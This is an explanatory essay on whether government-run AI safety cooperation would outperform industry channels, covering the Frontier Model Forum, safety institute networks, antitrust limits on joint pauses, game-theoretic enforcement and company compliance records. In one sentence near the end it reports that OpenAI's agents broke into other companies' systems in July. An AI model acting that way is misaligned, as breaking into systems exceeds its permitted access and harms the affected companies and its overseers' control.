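# Would state-run AI safety cooperation work better than industry channels?

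## Official and industry channels for AI safety cooperation

Countries can cooperate on AI safety through official or industry channels. In an official channel, governments, or bodies acting for them, exchange information or make agreements on AI safety. In an industry channel, AI companies exchange safety information or make promises on their own authority. Both kinds already exist, and both address the same worry. A model trained in one country can help an attacker in another, and a flaw that one developer finds in its safeguards may well exist in its competitors' safeguards too. People disagree about whether official channels would work better than industry ones.

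The disagreement became practical in 2026, when US officials began to make decisions that frontier developers (organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability) had mostly made alone. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of cyber risks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time during a preview period. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet that the US has a licensing regime for frontier models, though one without defined standards for when a model is safe to release. A month later two members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss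 made the case for export controls*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California followed in November with proposals for state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. By the end of November Congress had still passed no new law, so federal control rested on ad hoc instructions from officials.

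Under control of this kind, officials could absorb industry channels or cut them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, under the Department of Homeland Security, through which AI firms would share information about threats with one another and with the federal government. The firms already do something close to this among themselves, so the centre could absorb their channel. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that a senior cybersecurity official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for the centre. Officials could cut a channel by, for instance, treating what a company tells a foreign counterpart as a leak of national-security information. In either case, it would matter whether the official replacement could do the job.

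### Two meanings of "state-run"

"State-run" cooperation can mean that governments negotiate with each other while AI companies remain investor-owned. Each government must then get its own companies to comply, through legislation, licensing or persuasion. The phrase can also mean that the state controls the developers and negotiates for them, so the party that signs the agreement also trains the models.

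The US government has so far negotiated with other countries over AI companies that it does not own. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argued for expropriating these companies outright, on the grounds that they are a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Partial state ownership also has support on the right, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) treated as hypocrisy. Soft nationalization falls between negotiation and ownership. It is growing government control over privately owned AI companies through orders, contracts, access rules and reporting duties.

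An argument against state control of AI developers may not apply to negotiations between governments, and vice versa. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argued against central management or public ownership of the technology. That is a reason to keep developers out of state hands, but not a reason to stop governments from negotiating about what those developers do. The complaint that governments lack technical staff has more force against a government that only negotiates, because one that took over the developers would also take over their staff. Companies can also keep talking to each other while governments negotiate. Once a state controls its developers, however, they have no authority of their own to promise anything, and an industry channel in the strict sense no longer exists.

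### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry non-profit. The Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon and Meta as the other two members and requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a proven commitment to safety and security, and will contribute to the Forum's work. All six are US companies.

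In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that a firm may use the information it receives only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. These restrictions make sense among competitors, because a company has less to fear from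 describing a weakness if its rivals may not use the description to build a better product.

By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and practice documents on dual-use prompts, whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it said that the first year had led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security. These are the Forum's own claims, and it doesn't count the items shared or name a flaw that was fixed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

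In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carried a report that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which costs far less than building the same capability from scratch. It is adversarial when an outsider does it without permission. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies argue that copies may lack the original's guardrails, which is a safety concern. They also lose money to copying. According to one unnamed source, US officials estimate that it costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars in annual profit. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this work is safety cooperation and how much is defence of a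 market.

Even here, the firms limit what they share because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other. In a 2014 joint opinion, two US agencies said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but, as FDD pointed out, they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Data on how customers use a model might do both. The government therefore already influences this industry channel, if only by leaving the law unclear.

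### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety or security institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In November 2024, a group of these bodies and related government offices set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* gave its aim as "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

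After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", in line with a heavier emphasis on measuring what models can do. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

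The members had just completed their first joint guidance document when they met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which advises third-party evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and log and debug the process. The guidance is modest but useful, because institutes that test the same model in different ways can reach different verdicts, and common methods remove one source of disagreement. But the network took well over a year to produce the document, and it is not binding.

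The network publishes its guidance, so developers in any country, including China, can follow it. The Forum's members keep the information they share confidential, and they have little choice when it includes a collection of working jailbreaks. An official channel may therefore bring general methods to more developers, while an industry channel gives a few developers material that is too dangerous to publish.

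### The type of channel and the hostility of the partner

The Forum's members are all American, and the network's other members are on friendly terms with the United States. But the most prominent official contacts of 2026 were between rivals, the US and China. In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents pledged more cooperation on AI, days after Washington tightened China's access to AI technology and in the same week that Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

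The Forum's members trade jailbreaks routinely, while US and Chinese officials are still working out what to talk about. This doesn't show that companies cooperate better than governments, because the two cases differ in how far the parties trust each other as well as in the type of channel, and distrust alone might account for the result. A fairer test would hold the partner fixed and compare the Forum with the network.

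There is much less cooperation between rival countries to compare. The Forum has no Chinese member, three of its members pool information about Chinese firms, and in 2025 Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using its Claude models. Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries, provide some contact, but OpenAI and DeepSeek may not exchange warnings as readily as OpenAI and Google do.

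The Forum's six members are all subject to US law, so its record concerns cooperation between competitors more than between countries. It is only weak evidence of how well an industry channel would work between countries, even friendly ones.

### Five tasks, and what doing better would mean

AI safety cooperation covers five tasks: exchanging safety methods, warning of incidents, testing models, setting common rules and limiting development. A channel can be good at one task and useless at another, so comparing channels requires a separate definition of success for each task.

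The network's advice to evaluators and the Forum's datasets on dual-use prompts are both examples of exchanging safety methods. The better channel for this is the one whose methods reach more of the developers who need them and change how those developers build or test their models. Participants need a method worth sharing and a recipient able to use it, but they don't need power over one another.

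**Warning of incidents.** After Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an official channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such channels succeed if whoever discovers a problem can quickly reach someone able to act on it, with few serious incidents missed and few false alarms.

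The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, mutual and usually voluntary, and it suits near misses and early warning signs. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event of a defined severity, usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members have an interest in making this argument because they would bear that duty, but the mechanism is plausible. Governments can demand answers that a competitor cannot. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An official channel might therefore catch more of the serious cases but, if officials design it badly, discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

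CAISI already evaluates frontier models for the US government, and officials reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 in part to finish their testing framework. A testing arrangement works well if it finds dangerous capabilities before release and other countries trust the results enough not to repeat the tests. The testers therefore need skill, access to the model, and independence from the company that developed it.

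The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is modelled on the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how each lab should carry out its existing safety promises. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government stepped in further. Meta will probably stay outside the first round of assessments, and its chief executive, Mark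 Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Comparing rule-makers requires looking at both how strict their rules are and who follows them. A demanding standard that three willing companies adopt might reduce risk less than a looser one that also covers unwilling companies, or it might reduce risk more if those three build the most dangerous models.

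Limiting development is the hardest task, and there are few clear examples of it. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. That agreement limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict what developers train. In industry, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but the delay did not bind any other company.

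Here the better channel is the one that stops training or deployment that would otherwise have gone ahead, and stops it for all relevant developers at once. If one developer pauses while a less careful one overtakes it, the pause may do harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," in a passage that Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reproduces. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb costs that startups cannot.

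### The claims and the objections

Advocates of official channels make four claims:

- **Legitimacy**, the right to make a decision for others, or their acceptance that the decision-maker has that right: governments may decide about risks to the public, and companies have no such mandate.
- **Enforceability**, the degree to which breaking a promise brings a cost that the promiser cannot avoid: a state can punish a company that breaks a rule, whereas a company can often drop its own pledge at little cost.
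- **Verification**, gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement: states can send inspectors, demand records and use their intelligence services.
- **Coverage**, the share of relevant AI development, civilian and military, to which an agreement applies: a government can bind every developer on its territory, and a voluntary group binds only those who join.

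Critics raise three objections:

- **Technical depth:** the people best able to evaluate a frontier model mostly work for the companies that build such models.
- **Speed:** governments negotiate and legislate so slowly that a rule may arrive after the models that made it necessary.
- **Openness:** officials keep too much secret, from rival states and sometimes from the companies that could fix the problem.

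## Who may legitimately make safety agreements

A government or company that makes a safety agreement often decides something for people who took no part in it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which is a widespread belief in that right. The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries and attach consequences to breaking them. When such a body has the right to rule, its members have a reason to comply even with rules they dislike, as does someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules. In AI, a developer acting on such a reason would stop training at an agreed limit even if its own staff thought the limit unwise.

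Legitimacy is different from both legal authority and effectiveness. Anthropic may lawfully choose its customers, but that alone doesn't give it the right to decide which countries can defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. A secret pact between a few companies might cut risk sharply though nobody authorised it, and a treaty might change nothing even if every parliament ratified it.

Results can still support a claim to legitimacy. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, distinguishes two kinds of argument for accepting unwelcome decisions. The input-oriented argument is that rulers respond to what the community collectively prefers, usually because it elects them. The output-oriented argument is that rulers serve the community's common interest, in line with its norms and values. AI companies have almost no input-oriented claim, so their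 case depends on results.

### The argument for governments

The case for official channels is that safety agreements distribute risks and costs across the public, and whoever distributes them needs the public's authorisation and must answer to it. On this view, governments meet that condition and companies don't, so governments should make the agreements.

How far the first premise holds depends on the task. Buchanan and Keohane note that a rule about which side of the road to drive on raises no question of legitimacy, because it only coordinates people who have little reason to disagree. The institute network's guidance on running evaluations comes close to this, since a tester loses little by adopting it. A pause in development, by contrast, takes income from investors and perhaps treatments from patients, and a decision not to pause exposes everyone to whatever the model can do. Scharpf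 argues that the more sacrifice a decision imposes, the more legitimation it needs. On that view, the argument is very strong for limiting development, fairly strong for setting common rules, and very weak for exchanging safety methods.

The second premise is too strong. Carmakers decide how much to spend on brakes without a public vote, and the public has authorised such decisions only in a general way, through product law and liability. A defender of the premise can narrow it to harms that are very large, hard to reverse and impossible for individuals to avoid. Frontier AI may well pose such harms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes its risks as catastrophic, diffuse and falling largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But the premise then depends on the factual question of how dangerous the models are. Someone who thinks of them as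 ordinary software has no reason to demand more than ordinary product law.

Most of the objections are to the third premise, and the first is that some governments are unelected. Buchanan and Keohane deny that state consent is enough to make an international institution legitimate, because many states are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights. China's signature on a safety agreement would have legal force, but it wouldn't show that the Chinese public had authorised the terms. A promise from DeepSeek wouldn't show that either, so the official channel is no worse in this respect, though its advantage is smaller than it would be between two democracies. Washington could also accept Beijing's power to commit China without accepting its right to rule, and that may be enough for a working agreement.

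Elected governments can also fall short on legitimacy if they act in secret or without their legislatures. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third category, "throughput", to participation and results. It covers how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process of governing is. Talks about working jailbreaks or cyber capabilities can't be fully open, but governments could still publish the terms of an agreement, name the officials responsible and let a legislative committee hear the rest behind closed doors. If they do none of this, their only remaining advantage over the Frontier Model Forum is that voters can eventually remove them.

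A deal between two powers also affects countries that had no part in it. Scharpf (2009) called the European Union a "government of governments", in which each member state asks its own citizens to comply and has to justify the demand to them. A US-Chinese cap on training would have no such link to the public in Brazil, for example. If the cap restrained only American and Chinese developers, Brazilians might lose access to future models, but that can happen whenever a country regulates its own exporters. The objection to the cap is much stronger if the two powers also use their control of chips to make Brazilian developers comply, because Brazil would then be subject to a rule that its government neither made nor accepted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest that bilateral talks could grow into a network of specialised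 regulators from many countries. They want the network to stay strictly non-regulatory, so it would avoid this problem but could not set binding limits.

Companies can reply that someone has to act and no public body does. Felstead reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. The choice may therefore be between a company's decision and no decision. Buchanan and Keohane's warning against making the best the enemy of the good applies here, since people who support only ideal institutions may get none. This is a fair argument for a stopgap, but a company that relies on it should give way once a competent public body exists, and shouldn't lobby to prevent one from being created. The lack of a regulator justifies a company in holding back its own dangerous model, but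 it doesn't show that some companies may set the rules for others.

### Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could harden their systems against attacks that such a model makes possible. The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but included no Chinese institutions. Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

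On one view, Anthropic needed no special legitimacy to refuse the request, because it was declining to hand over something it owned, not making a rule for China or punishing anyone. Agreeing would have been at least as political, since the model could help attackers as well as defenders, so the company had no neutral option once it received the request.

But the decision also determined who could protect themselves. Organisations inside Glasswing could find and repair flaws early, while a Chinese hospital running the same software could not. The decision affected diplomacy too. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the Mythos announcement as the turning point in the push to restart US-Chinese talks on AI risk. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that by August, officials in Beijing saw that such models could be used as offensive weapons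 and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. A private company had in effect set part of the agenda between two governments, without the American or Chinese public having any formal say.

The US government then made a similar decision itself, which allows a rough comparison. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive cyber and biology requests. Three days later Washington told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). DW, citing the New York Times, noted that the order could have kept Anthropic's own employees in Canada and the UK from using the models. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut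 down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply and had not been told earlier of a national-security threat. Anthropic disabled both models. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let it supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). By mid-July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users.

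The Commerce Department was stricter than Anthropic, shut out allies as well as rivals, and gave little notice. Its decision was more accountable, since American voters can punish an administration for it and a foreign government can complain to the officials who made it. The difference matters little to China, because neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department answers to anyone there. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping access to US models off the agenda of the bilateral talks because the subject is too politically contentious in Washington. The case supports the claim that companies lack a mandate for decisions of this size, but it gives much less support to the idea that the people excluded by such decisions find them more acceptable when a government makes them.

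### What antitrust law lets companies promise

Anthropic could refuse the think tank by itself, but an agreement between competitors raises a separate legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on such agreements, prohibits those "in restraint of trade". It also covers trade with foreign nations, so it could apply to a pause agreed with a Chinese developer.

A court would first look for an agreement. A developer that stops work alone hasn't made one, even if it hopes others will follow. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model was lawful for this reason.

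Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because the parties promise to stop developing and releasing products. The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college football, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because sports teams can't offer a contest at all without agreeing on some restraints. AI developers would have a harder time showing that their product can't exist without agreements to pause.

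Even if the companies won that point, a court might still strike down the pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause because the risks could be catastrophic. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who needn't follow the federal government's view.

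The danger depends on how the pause is designed. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examined four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume only when they have met specified safety thresholds.

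| Design | Who commits to what | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause after a failed test | High, because it resembles a bare limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with one auditor, whose findings about one can stop the others | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
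| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation obliges developers to pause | None from compliance itself |

The features that make a pause believable also make it legally dangerous. Firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for leaving help persuade a competitor that the others will really stop, but they also give a plaintiff good evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

Sharing safety information carries less antitrust risk because it doesn't normally reduce what anyone sells. If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak, both can keep releasing models, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The risk rises when the exchange includes commercial details such as release dates, which could help the companies avoid competing. Access to a competitor's unreleased model can accidentally reveal some of these details. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's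 models in 2025, they used only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. That is a guess, since a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice just as well.

Felstead's proposed reforms would do more for information sharing than for pauses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for exchanging data on cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar one for "frontier model risk". The draft covers exchanges of information and assistance, which doesn't obviously include a promise to stop training. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product,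 so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses. Felstead would allow only pauses that respond to a specific safety trigger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

Regulators could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry on the subject. New guidelines could state when the agencies would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason. The old ones presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose partners held no more than 20% of a market, but that threshold would give little help to the leading AI developers. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Neither new guidelines nor an advance review would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

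A legal duty to pause would remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. This gives official channels an advantage when the task is limiting development, though Congress could reduce it by granting an exemption. The engineers' case also gives the legitimacy argument some legal support. The association claimed to know better than the market what public safety required, and the Court held in effect that this was a decision for Congress. The same reasoning would apply to an AI industry that decided by itself how much AI the public should get.

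### The Logan Act

Companies that talk to foreign officials sometimes worry about a different law, the Logan Act of 1799. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for a US citizen to deal with a foreign government or its agents without US government authority in order to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions.

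The Logan Act rarely matters for AI safety, and lack of prosecution is only one reason. A conversation between OpenAI and DeepSeek about jailbreaks involves no foreign government, unless DeepSeek is acting as Beijing's agent, and exchanging test methods isn't an attempt to influence a dispute. The Act would be more likely to apply if an American developer offered Beijing a limit on its models in return for a concession over chip controls. Even then, US officials would have better tools. The June order showed that they can use export controls to cut off access to a model within hours, without proving intent.

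### Delegated authority

Defenders of industry channels can accept much of this and reply that governments may delegate. Congress could authorise developers to negotiate a pause, or let an industry body write binding standards under public supervision. The United States has done something similar in emergencies. In 2020, for example, it used the Defense Production Act to sponsor agreements between suppliers of medical equipment, and companies that kept to the approved terms had an antitrust defence.

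Delegation has to be formal to protect companies from antitrust liability. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, but informal encouragement from officials protects them poorly. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that such knowledge, or even tacit approval, gave them no immunity. An industry body authorized by statute would be much better protected than one with only the administration's support.

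A company with delegated powers gets its authority from the government, which can withdraw it and remains answerable for how the company uses it. Anyone who defends company agreements on this basis gives up the claim that companies may impose limits on the public in their own right. They can still argue that companies should do the negotiating, since a government might reasonably leave the terms to people who understand the models.

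No government can delegate more authority than it has. An American statute could allow OpenAI and Anthropic to agree a pause, but it couldn't give them authority over DeepSeek. Beijing would have to authorise its own developers, and the two governments would first have to agree on what their companies could settle.

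## What happens when a promise is broken

A promise can be legally binding without being enforceable. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The ruling was binding, but the court cannot enforce its own judgments, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

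A voluntary pledge can also have some legal force. If a US company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can sue it for deceiving them. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less.

Inside a country, the state can penalize a company without its consent. A typical case is the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which started to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, that individuals can complain or go to court themselves, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company can appeal against a fine but can't veto it.

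When one country breaks a promise to another, the wronged government can retaliate with tariffs or export controls, warn others that its partner is unreliable, or leave the agreement. Any of these may also hurt the government that does it, and a powerful offender can hit back. Companies are in a similar position with one another. OpenAI can't fine Google for withholding news of a jailbreak, but it can stop sharing its own. Official channels are therefore easier to enforce only because states have power over companies, and that advantage doesn't extend to promises between states.

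### How a fine changes the incentive to cheat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, gives a rough idea of how much difference a penalty makes. Suppose two developers choose each round whether to restrain development or race. If both restrain, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

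Restraint can survive if the game continues and each developer responds to cheating by racing in every later round. A developer that cheats then gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much weight the developer gives to future payoffs. With a weight of 0.5, a payoff in the next round counts half as much as one now, and a payoff in the round after that counts a quarter as much. The later losses then add up to 2, which cancels the gain. In general, restraint holds if the weight is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for cheating alone, R for joint restraint and P for joint racing. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

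If a regulator imposes an expected fine of 1 for the first breach, cheating alone brings in 4 rather than 5, and the required weight falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. A developer with a weight of 0.4 would cheat without the fine but keep its promise with it. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if only one breach in ten is detected, a fine of 10 deters no more than a certain fine of 1.

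Two governments playing the same game can't impose this fine on each other the way a government can impose it on a company. So they need a weight of 0.5, unless one of them is willing to add sanctions and bear the cost.

A developer that expects a decisive early lead puts less weight on the future. If it would normally use a weight of 0.9 but thinks that each round has a 50% chance of settling the race for good, its effective weight is 0.45, because half the time there will be no later round in which anyone can punish it. That is too low for restraint without a fine, though still high enough with one. The lead may also raise the payoff for cheating, and then a small fine hardly matters:

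| Payoff for cheating alone | Expected fine | Weight on the future needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |

Believing that the race is dangerous has the opposite effect. If developers think joint racing will probably end in disaster, and so value it at −5 rather than 1, the required weight falls to 0.2 even without a fine. People who disagree about whether AI companies need a regulator to keep their promises may therefore really disagree about how large the prize is and how dangerous the race is.

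The model is very simple, with two players who see each other's choices immediately. Even when the weight is high enough to make restraint stable, mutual racing is also stable, because neither player gains by stopping alone.

### The company record

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reporting publicly on capabilities. The White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action", but it set no penalty for breaking them and created no body to monitor them.

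*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

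The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

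These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies have a good reason not to publish details of how they guard model weights, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they hadn't promised to publish anything. The scoring was also too generous in places, giving many companies full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The scores don't show whether the pledges changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed.

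The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety practices. But the commitments also fit its members' businesses best. Salesforce, for example, had much less reason than OpenAI to write a policy on securing the weights of a frontier model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made firmer promises. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still not published a framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). Publishing a framework takes the least effort of any part of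 the promise and is the easiest part for outsiders to check, so 60% compliance after eighteen months is poor.

Existing frameworks often give companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A company that adopted the best current practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. In the game, a vague promise lowers the expected fine to nearly nothing even where a regulator exists, because the regulator can't prove a breach. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have at least promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

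Anthropic had made a more specific pledge, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic didn't break the pledge, since it changed the policy openly before any pause fell due, but the result was much the same for anyone relying on it. No regulator could object and no other company had a right to compensation, so the main damage was to Anthropic's reputation.

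The change makes sense in the game, where a company that pauses while its rivals race gets 0. Anthropic had promised to accept that outcome without any promise from the others. Its new policy commits it to restraint only when it has enough of a lead to hold back. Voluntary restraint can still be useful. Anthropic later delayed the training of its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. But each company chose to act when it judged that wise, and a partner can't plan around a pause that the other side may not choose.

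### Responsible Care

The evidence on AI pledges covers only a few years and has no comparison group, but a study of the US chemical industry covers a longer period and has one. The industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry in the US had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and the public didn't distinguish between careful and careless companies.

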